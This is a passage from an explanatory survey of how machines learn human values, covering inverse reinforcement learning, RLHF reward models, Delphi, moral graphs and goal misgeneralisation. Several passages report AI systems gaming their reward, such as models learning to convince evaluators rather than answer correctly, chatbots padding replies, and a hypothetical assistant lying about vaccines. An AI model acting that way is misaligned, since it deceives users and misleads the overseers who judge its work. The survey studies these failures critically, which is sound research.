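On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left. A machine that learned the wrong one on the slippery grid would therefore do the opposite of what the person wants. Something similar happens at the bakery if the machine plans with a discount factor of 0.8. The bonus for arriving is still 90 but the penalty counts for only 80, so stopping there yields a spurious gain of 10. Even a small change in the discount factor can matter if the bonus and penalty are large. With a bonus of 9,000 and a penalty of 10,000, a discount factor of 0.89 would add 100.

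Skalse and Abate prove that any difference in how the surroundings respond to actions, however slight, allows the largest possible error. This worst-case result shows that the data permit a terrible reward function, but a sensible algorithm might never pick one as odd as −1 and 2. Researchers can also rule out the slippery-grid problem by considering only reward functions that depend on the situation and the action, not on where the action leads. Even then, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the ambiguity from shaping remains, however rich the data are.

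*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a condition that would remove the ambiguity altogether. The researcher must already know a way of acting that has an expected reward of exactly zero in every situation. This is a lot to know about Ann, and the researcher couldn't learn it by watching her cycle to work.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Nobody is exactly noisily rational, so it matters how much a small error in the assumed planner affects the learned reward function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the reward function's error on a scale from 0, where the function ranks all policies correctly, to 1, the largest possible error.

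With unlimited data, a wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the learned rewards and doesn't change their ranking. The overconfident machine misjudged Ann's route because it drew a firm conclusion from a single ride. Other mistakes are much worse. If the machine is even slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future, or about how that person's actions lead to outcomes, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. Published estimates of human discount rates vary fairly widely, and much research suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate.

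Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as bad. If β is 1 and the park is worth 0.001 more to Ann than the high street, she takes the park on 50.025% of mornings. If it is worth 0.001 less, she takes it on 49.975%, so a tiny error in the recorded frequencies would reverse the inferred preference. The reversal may matter little to someone as close to indifferent as Ann, but it would matter to people who care a great deal and act almost at random because they are bad at the task.

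These are also worst cases, but simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan suggest that the problem is not confined to them. Better models of the person reduced the errors in those simulations, and the theorems do not rule out useful approximations. But the theorems do mean that a nearly correct model of people does not guarantee nearly correct learned values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a method with the wrong model of behaviour can still produce a well-defined answer, which need not be the person's actual reward function.

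### What people assume about each other

People do work out each other's values every day. If Ben bites into his sandwich and grimaces, everyone at the table will conclude that he picked up the wrong can. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about wants and mistakes that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones will be enough for a machine to infer human values.

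Anyone who raises this objection in effect accepts the argument and proposes a way forward, since the argument rules out learning values from behaviour alone but not from behaviour plus something else. Assuming that people mostly do what gets them what they want would be enough to dismiss the anti-rational Ben, but not for a machine to identify which of his purchases are mistakes. People often agree about what counts as a mistake in cases like the can of fish, but they agree less consistently in others. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

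Already knowing that Ben hates anchovies would help, as de Font-Reaulx suggests, but someone had to learn that first, perhaps by seeing him pick anchovies off a pizza and assuming that he meant to.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses another option, which is to learn the planner from people whose reward functions are already known. This adds the assumption that people pursue their own values the same way they pursued the known ones. That is probably safer than assuming noisy rationality, at least for tasks like those in the data.

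### More situations and more kinds of evidence

Observing a person in varied surroundings helps with the milder ambiguity. Seeing them walk on both the slippery grid and the dry one shows which reward function is right. But variety does not help separate a planner from a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's machine is already given what Ben would do in every shop in the world, and it still cannot rule out the anti-rational Ben, who would do the same thing in all of them.

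Watching someone improve might reveal more, if we assume that practice brings people closer to what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that observes a person who is still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the person's reward function and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This approach still needs an assumption about the planner, though a weaker one than usual, since the person can start out making poor choices.

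Combining different kinds of evidence can also reduce ambiguity about values. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each can resolve something the other can't. But most of the sources they examined leave similar questions unresolved when the environment stays the same.

A machine can sometimes learn more about a person's values by choosing which demonstrations to ask for. People who demonstrate a task to a robot attend to some features of it and neglect others, and the robot may wrongly infer that they don't care about the neglected ones. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot request extra demonstrations in which the person attends to the neglected features. The robot then assumes a high β for those features in the new demonstrations, and assumes that the person's values are the same in the old and new demonstrations.

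Asking Ben what he wanted would usually work. But his answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Ben would give the same answer as the real one, so the machine has to assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants. For a can of fish, that is much safer than assuming he never misreads a label.

Unlike behaviour alone, evidence about how someone reached a decision could help distinguish between values that lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, he is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think she will probably win because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think she will probably lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in that hand, but both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we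 could check whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence. We would first need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, which is itself a hard problem.

### Whether prediction is enough

For some purposes, none of this matters as long as the machine predicts people accurately. A shopkeeper deciding how many cans to stock needs to know what Ben will buy, not why. The same goes for a machine that only has to imitate an expert.

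A machine meant to help Ben has to do things he would not have done himself, such as telling him that he has the wrong can. All four accounts of Ben predict his behaviour equally well, so the machine cannot use accuracy to choose the one under which it should tell him.

Prediction is an even worse standard for a machine that can influence people, because the machine can improve its predictions by making people more predictable. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that existing systems may already show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from the sales that people really like the products. Such a system could forecast sales perfectly and still be wrong about what people like. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine overrides someone's values when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves those values badly. However, the machine would have to know the person's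 values to apply that test.

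## Learning values from comparisons, judgements and interviews

A machine's designer can show Ben two baskets and ask which is better, instead of having the machine watch him shop. This method still relies on his answers being accurate, but the designer chooses the questions and can ask about baskets Ben would never fill himself. People can also judge things they couldn't do. For example, most people couldn't make a robot do a backflip, but they can tell which of two attempts came closer.

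### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it gives each item a hidden strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). If we write each strength as eʳ, where r is the item's reward, this becomes

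P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a β of 1, so a reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better item, as in the example of Ann's tea and coffee.

For a chatbot, the items are replies. Engineers take a trained language model and change its final layer so that it outputs a single number, the reward. They then adjust the network to make this loss as small as possible across all the recorded comparisons:

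loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose Ben asks what to do with his anchovies and sees two replies, a recipe and a history of the anchovy trade. He picks the recipe, but the network scores it 0.5 and the history 1.0. This gives his choice a probability of σ(0.5 − 1.0), or 38%, for a loss of 0.97. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once they reach 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The push to widen the gap equals 1 minus the probability, so it has fallen from 0.62 to 0.27, and the choices that change the network most are those it predicted badly.

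With many raters, the best-fitting gap depends on how they split. If three in four prefer the recipe, it is log 3, or about 1.1. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. It is 4.6 if 99% of raters prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, but only 0.4 if they split 60 to 40 over advice about a dying parent.

A later survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), notes that comparisons identify only differences in reward. Adding 10 to every score is harmless because it leaves those differences unchanged. But if the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons also can't identify the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair. For example, if the two replies in every pair are equally honest, the data contain no information about how much honesty matters, yet the reward model will still score dishonest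 replies it is later given.

### Training a system on the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, engineers use a reward model's ratings to train another system. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this could work for large neural networks with a practical amount of human feedback. They trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without giving them the score. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model learned to predict their choices from the total reward it assigned to each clip, while the system being trained learned to maximise that reward.

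Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake is close to zero when one clip is much better than the other, but people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. Results with 5,500 comparisons on Atari games were mixed, and in one game the agent never got past the first level. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip by hand, but the researchers taught a robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

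In one variant, all the comparisons were collected at the start of training. A system trained this way to play Pong, a table-tennis video game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. As its play changed, the system reached situations that the early comparisons had not covered, and the reward model scored them wrongly. Continuing to ask people for comparisons during training fixed this, but it only works if people can still judge what the system is doing.

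Developers later used RLHF to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, who also study reward models that score several attributes, give the usual objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply, π is the system in training and π_ref is the system before this training. KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/λ), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the system starts out equally likely to give Ben the recipe or the history, and the recipe's reward is higher by 1. If λ is 1, the trained system gives the recipe 73% of the time, exactly as often as raters would choose it. If λ is 0.1, the weaker penalty turns this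 majority preference into a near certainty, and the system gives the recipe more than 99.9% of the time.

### Learning from moral judgements

A comparison shows which of two options is better, but both may be terrible. A moral judgement of a single action avoids this problem. In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an online system trained on such judgements. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full.

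Delphi is a language model trained to predict 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, which were combined from four datasets and made mostly by educated white Americans. It takes a short description and returns a short verdict. Its verdict on killing a bear is "it's wrong", on killing a bear to save a child "it's okay", and on killing a bear to please a child "it's wrong". Delphi was inspired by the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to find the patterns behind people's moral views by collecting their judgements of many cases.

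On cases held back from training, Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from 2023. The comparison favours Delphi, because GPT-4 had no special training on these datasets and far stronger models have since replaced it. Delphi's sample efficiency is more interesting, since it reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples. The other 99.9% added about six points. Most of the cases were probably easy for a network that already knew a lot about everyday life.

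The held-back cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so they tested Delphi only on familiar kinds of cases. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations by adding context to simple actions, such as adding "during working hours" to "ignoring a phone call from a friend". When the context made people judge an action more or less favourably, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction. Agreement was 74.5% when the size of the shift was also counted. Variety in the training data helped more than volume did. Training on a mix of simple and more complicated cases gave higher accuracy than training on a set seven times as large that contained only simple cases.

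Delphi did much worse when the public used it. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts from it, and the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but $15 billion as wasteful.

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues paired 38 human rights with 213 groups of people and checked whether Delphi agreed that each group has each right. It disagreed in 1.3% of cases overall, but in about 6% of cases for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall figure to 0.2%, so some of the errors may come from treating a moral claim as a description of the world. Other errors reflected whose judgements were in the data. For example, Delphi labelled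 eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

The researchers tried two fixes. Adding people's judgements of questions from the public website cut the disagreements about rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid system that splits a situation into parts, applies ten general rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. It was 3.7% more accurate on situations chosen to make Delphi err, and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. Written rules seem to help most in situations the examples don't cover, but the gain is modest for such a complex system.

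Even a perfect Delphi would only predict what these crowdworkers think, and they could be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* points out that designers whose AI learns morality from data still have to decide whose data to use, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical.

### Asking people what they pay attention to

Delphi's training data mostly record people's verdicts, not what they had in mind when they reached them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect this missing information through interviews. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental". If you are picking a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you might look for one that is open and is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion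 reflects something you care about for its own sake.

A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about how an AI system should respond to a difficult question. Many people began with a rule or a slogan, such as "abortion is murder". The chatbot then asked what good the rule protects, when the person had lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card", which lists what a person attends to when acting on a value. Honesty can produce several cards, because one person attends to how strong the evidence for a claim is and another to whether their words feel true to themselves.

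The cards do not show which value should guide a reply, so Klingefjord and colleagues asked people which values are wiser. They count value B as wiser than value A in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A there. This may be because B clarifies what was important about A or balances A with something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

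They then ranked the values with PageRank, a method Google made famous for ranking web pages. If one participant finds A wiser than B and another finds D wiser than A, then D also gets credit from the first participant's vote. In a question about abortion, a value that women who had considered an abortion often expressed moved up in this ranking, even though it slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

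The trial involved 500 Americans and three questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion and one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

This is surprisingly high agreement for such topics, but the method makes agreement likely. GPT-4 wrote each story so that the change of values would look like a gain in wisdom, and a persuasive story could make almost any change look like progress. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much the stories swayed people. A better test would include stories that argue for the reverse change.

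They also tested whether the values carry over to other situations. Participants saw cards from interviews about their own question mixed with cards from interviews about the other two, and picked those they thought would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2% of the time from their own question's cards and 38.3% of the time from the others. The near-equal rates are encouraging, but the software had already selected cards similar to the participant's own value, and we would also expect equal rates if the cards were too general to favour any question. All three questions are about what a chatbot should tell someone, so the test provides little evidence about situations unlike any that people have faced. Klingefjord and colleagues think the graph may do poorly there, since nobody has become wise about such situations yet.

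### Whether people give the same answer twice

A designer who asks each person once assumes that they would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session.

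In the larger of two studies, 52 participants almost never changed their minds about pairs of patients on which nearly everyone agreed. On three controversial pairs, they gave their own usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people never changed an answer on any of the repeated pairs. Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones, which suggests that they were not being careless. They changed their answers most often when a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores.

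So far, this fits the Bradley-Terry model, which treats close calls as nearly coin tosses. But Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 83% of all pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on about 78%. For a simulated person who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the figure was 89%, so much of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. The rest could be random wavering or real changes of mind, and these figures don't show which. Either way, a system trained on one session's answers could give a kidney to a patient whom the same person would have turned down on another day.

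For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they make these choices. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgements. Half of the 20 used cut-offs or other rules that do not fit a simple weighted sum, and many simplified hard cases by ignoring some of a patient's features.

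A weighted sum can match such rules well on familiar cases and fail on new ones. Suppose Ann thinks having children to look after should count in a patient's favour, but the number of children should not. A weighted sum fitted to patients with one child or none will match her view of those patients, but it will rank a patient with five children far above a patient with one, although she regards them as equal.

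*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds models from the kinds of rules that people described in these interviews. The models were tested alongside Bradley-Terry and other standard models, and achieved high accuracy on every kidney dataset in the paper. They also show more clearly how each person decides. This may matter more than a point or two of accuracy, because someone can read a rule and ask Ann whether it is really hers before a machine applies it to patients unlike those in the survey.

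Forced choices also hide hesitation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that hesitation is widespread in studies of these dilemmas, even under controlled conditions. Christiano and colleagues let their raters mark two clips as impossible to compare, but left those pairs out of the data. A reward model trained this way has no examples of pairs that people cannot rank, but it still scores both options.

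### Whether a comparison expresses a value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than noisy answers. They criticise what they call preferentist assumptions. These assumptions hold that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences and that rational agents maximise expected utility. They also hold that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or some combination of preferences if it serves many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

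RLHF gives them some support, because a rater's choice often isn't a personal preference. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a short description of each task. For one simulated robot, they asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Those choices expressed the researchers' instructions and are weak evidence of what the contractors themselves valued. Likewise, a rater who follows a company's guidelines is judging how well a reply meets a standard.

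Even when raters express their own values, one may prefer a short reply because it admits uncertainty, and another because they are in a hurry. Both choices train the reward model the same way, unless the raters also give their reasons.

Combining people's preferences can also lose information about them. Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three replies the same score, as it would if no rater had a preference.

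Defenders of comparisons can reply that preferences can be evidence of values without being values themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues cite philosophers who show how preferences could follow from a set of underlying values. If they do, comparisons carry information about those values, though inferring the values from preferences is again underdetermined. A designer could also accept that machines should follow negotiated standards and still need people to judge whether a reply meets them.

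## How a learned value goes wrong in new situations

A reward model can accurately predict raters' choices between the kinds of replies they compared and still misjudge other kinds. The more general failure is misgeneralisation, in which a system acts competently in a new situation but pursues something its designers didn't intend. The shopping assistant that comes back from a holiday shop with sardines is an example, since it can still find the shelf, pick out the blue cans and pay.

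Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show how this failure differs from incompetence. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner around obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although its inputs included its past rewards. It would have scored better by standing still. Greater ability can make this kind of failure worse. In an example from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system that plans with a biased reward model pursues the wrong goal more effectively as it gets better at predicting the effects of its actions.

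A system can also behave badly because its reward was wrongly written, in which case it scores well on that reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Those systems did what their training rewarded. This fault differs from misgeneralisation, in which a system scores badly on a reward that was right.

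*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together, and it can be hard to tell which one caused a failure. InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues could not tell which of two explanations was correct. Its training questions may have been mostly harmless, so that it learned to be informative whatever the question. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred that reply, in which case the reward was at fault.

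### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known demonstration. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

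The reward was exactly what the designers wanted, but in every training level, going right earned as much as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

To find out more precisely what the agent had learned, the researchers let it pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so this part and the part that chooses actions had learned different wrong goals from the same experience.

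A success rate can hide this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59% of the new levels. But a program that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in its path.

Armstrong and colleagues then used their company's own algorithm to produce two reward functions that fitted the training data. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures, and an agent trained on the chosen function got the coin in 72% of levels. Unlike the standard agent, this agent had also practised in the new levels, so the comparison slightly favours it. Even so, the person had to supply only one bit of information that was missing from 200 million steps of training.

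### Two features that always coincide

The shopping assistant shows how this happens. Suppose it scores each can by two features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if not:

r = w₁ · tuna + w₂ · blue

In Ben's usual shop, all the tuna cans are blue and no other cans are. A can of tuna therefore scores w₁ + w₂ and a can of sardines scores 0. If Ben picks tuna over sardines 88% of the time, the gap between their scores is 2 under the Bradley-Terry model. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit his choices perfectly.

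In the holiday shop, tuna comes in red cans and scores w₁, while sardines come in blue cans and score w₂. The gap between the scores is now w₁ − w₂, so pairs of weights that gave the same predictions at home give very different ones here.

| Weight on tuna | Weight on blue | Predicted chance that Ben picks tuna at home | Predicted chance on holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
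| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

A million more choices from the home shop would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the weights, but would not show how to divide it. This is the same underdetermination found in inverse reinforcement learning. It arose in CoinRun even though the designers had written the reward themselves, because the agent received that reward only in levels where the two goals agreed.

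Different pairs of weights fit the data equally well, so the training procedure determines which pair the assistant learns. A common procedure starts with both weights at 0 and repeatedly changes each one in proportion to the size of its feature. If the features are the same size, it ends with a weight of 1 on each. But if colour stands out more, so that a blue can registers as 3 instead of 1, the weight on blue grows three times as fast, and each unit of that weight adds three times as much to the gap. By the time the gap reaches 2, colour contributes 1.8 of it and tuna only 0.2. On holiday, this assistant gives tuna a 17% chance, because it relies mostly on the feature that was easiest to detect in Ben's shop.

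### Which feature wins

Designers would benefit from knowing in advance which features a system will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes but found that they usually favoured shape over colour, so a rule of thumb from one set of mazes evidently does not carry over to another.

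Brown and Young did find consistent preferences within their own mazes. They trained 108 agents, each on one goal object or on two in succession, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents saw only one object at a time.

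The order of training also mattered. The agent stayed attracted to features of the first goal after training on the second, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. The example of the cans suggests why. If the assistant has already learned a weight of 2 on blue, its predictions match Ben's choices, so training has no error to correct by adding a weight on tuna.

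Brown and Young used these regularities to build a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. A similar model for chatbots would be useful, since they also go through several stages of training, but preferences between coloured shapes in a maze are very different from a chatbot's values.

### Cases that tell the features apart

In principle, a few red cans of tuna would show which feature matters to Ben. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

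A few training examples that separate the right goal from the wrong one are not always enough to teach the right goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of such examples in three maze games. In two games, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough. If tuna comes in a red can on only one shopping trip in a hundred, an assistant that identifies tuna by its usual can colour is still right 99% of the time, and training that stops when the results are nearly perfect may never correct it.

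Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the situations where the agent's regret, or shortfall from the best possible result, is largest. An assistant that chooses cans by colour has no regret in Ben's usual shop but a lot wherever tuna comes in red cans, so it would get more practice with red cans. The researchers prove that an agent that nearly minimises its worst regret will do nearly as well as possible in any mix of the situations considered. In the experiments, this approach often worked with far fewer levels that expose a wrong goal than standard training needed. But in the most complicated game, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated regret badly.

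The method also needs a correct reward in the cases that show whether the right value was learned. The designer of a maze can supply one, but for human values, nobody may have judged those cases yet.

A designer can't vary every feature of the training cases. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, she asks for a video call, but the assistant presses her to go to a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. No training case included a pandemic, but none included a world war or a shortage of cheap clean water either.

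### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

Language models can misgeneralise without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, ten examples of sums with two unknown quantities. In each example, the model had to ask for both quantities before answering. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?"

Reward models are vulnerable to the same problem because good replies share many features. If raters prefer informative replies, and informative replies tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length. A chatbot trained on its scores can then score higher by padding its replies. Other possible shortcuts include formatting and agreeing with the user. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that several reward models for mathematics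 were instead biased against longer solutions, so even the direction of a shortcut depends on the data.

Earlier fixes for length bias required engineers to name length as the feature to ignore. Yang and colleagues designed a reward model called CausalRM that doesn't require them to name the feature. A standard reward model turns a prompt and reply into a long list of numbers and computes the score from all of them. CausalRM converts that list into two shorter ones, of 128 and 512 numbers, and computes the score from the first alone. A small opposing network is trained to predict raters' choices from the second list, while CausalRM is trained to divide the information between the lists so that those predictions fail. Another network is trained to reconstruct the original list from the two shorter ones, which stops the model from discarding information. Penalties also limit how much information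 each shorter list holds.

The researchers tested how often each model gave the higher score to the preferred reply. In one test they planted a spurious feature, the opening phrase "Sure, here is the response:". They added it to 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both kinds in the test data.

| Test | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
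| Mathematics, familiar datasets | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, new datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, familiar datasets | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, new datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, familiar datasets | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, new datasets | 53.9% | 61.2% |

The gains are small on ordinary data and large on familiar dialogue with the planted phrase. CausalRM's average score also varied less across mathematical solutions of different lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods explicitly designed to ignore length.

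These differences can have large effects when another system is trained on the scores. When a language model was trained with the reward model InfoRM, its accuracy on familiar mathematics problems fell from 67% to 48%, as it increasingly produced incomplete solutions with no final answer. When it was trained with CausalRM instead, accuracy rose to 74%.

It is not obvious why the design works. A spurious feature is a problem because it helps to predict raters' choices in training, so the opposing network should push it out of the second list and towards the first, where it can affect the score. The information penalty on the first list might keep it out, but removing the penalty lowered accuracy by only half a point on the familiar dialogue with the planted phrase, and by about four points on the new datasets.

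The planted phrase was also easier to identify as spurious than Ben's blue cans. A model that relied only on the phrase, and guessed when it didn't distinguish the replies, would be right on about 80% of the training pairs. Other evidence in those pairs could show that something else mattered. If the phrase had appeared in every preferred reply and no rejected one, the comparisons could not have ruled it out as the reason. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the relevant and spurious factors can be separated. They prove that it can recover the relevant ones under certain conditions, including enough variation in the data.

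### What would make an extension correct

Someone also has to decide which features are spurious. Hardly anyone would defend a stock opening phrase as a reason to prefer a reply, but length is less clear, since a person who asks for a bedtime story may want a long one. Likewise, Langosco and colleagues count the choice of the yellow gem as misgeneralisation only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines, because the training is equally consistent with collecting lines and collecting yellow objects.

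When a machine extends a factual belief to a new situation, people can test the result. If a machine that has only seen rocks fall on Earth predicts how they fall on the Moon, someone can go there and drop one. Stuart Armstrong argues that values have no comparable test. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he denies that there is any true essence of human value for a machine to find. Whether an extension is good is itself a value judgement, and that judgement also has to be extended to the new situation.

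Some concepts have more than one natural successor. Armstrong's example is temperature, which began as the observation that some days feel hot and others cold. One successor is the physicist's quantity, defined through energy and entropy, and another is the study of how people feel heat. Moral concepts can move even further from their original meaning. Armstrong regards votes for women as a successful extension of "all men are created equal", although it went well beyond what its writers intended. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because humans are clearly distinct from other animals. If large numbers of Neanderthals had survived, it would be much harder to say what human rights required.

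The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that some extensions are plainly correct. For example, he wants a high bank balance. The blockchain, the record of Bitcoin transactions, reaches a new length almost every day, so one could invent a value that favours a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low balance afterwards. That value fits everything Filan has done so far, but it is obviously wrong.

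Armstrong agreed that a machine should reject it, and suggested averaging over the possible extensions so that the odd ones cancel out. Filan pointed out that averaging a value with its exact opposite leaves no value. Armstrong replied that a sudden loss of interest in human life is about as plausible as a sudden doubling of that interest, so these departures cancel and leave the original value in place. This works only if the machine already considers a complete reversal much less likely than no change. To justify that assumption, Armstrong appealed to simplicity and to the fact that people, when asked, say they do not want their values to flip for no reason.

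The second of these appeals comes close to the main alternative view, that an extension is correct if the people concerned would endorse it on reflection. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman rely on a similar idea when they ask whether someone who has moved from one value to another has become wiser. A machine's extension is then a prediction about what people would endorse, and it can be wrong. In 1900, for example, a machine could have predicted whether Americans who knew what aeroplanes could do would still want landowners to control the sky, and by 1946 there was a rough answer to check the prediction against.

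Armstrong does not reject this approach, and one of the listed options is to idealise human feedback in whatever way people themselves would accept as an improvement. But someone still has to decide what counts as good reflection, including how much people should know and who should explain it to them.

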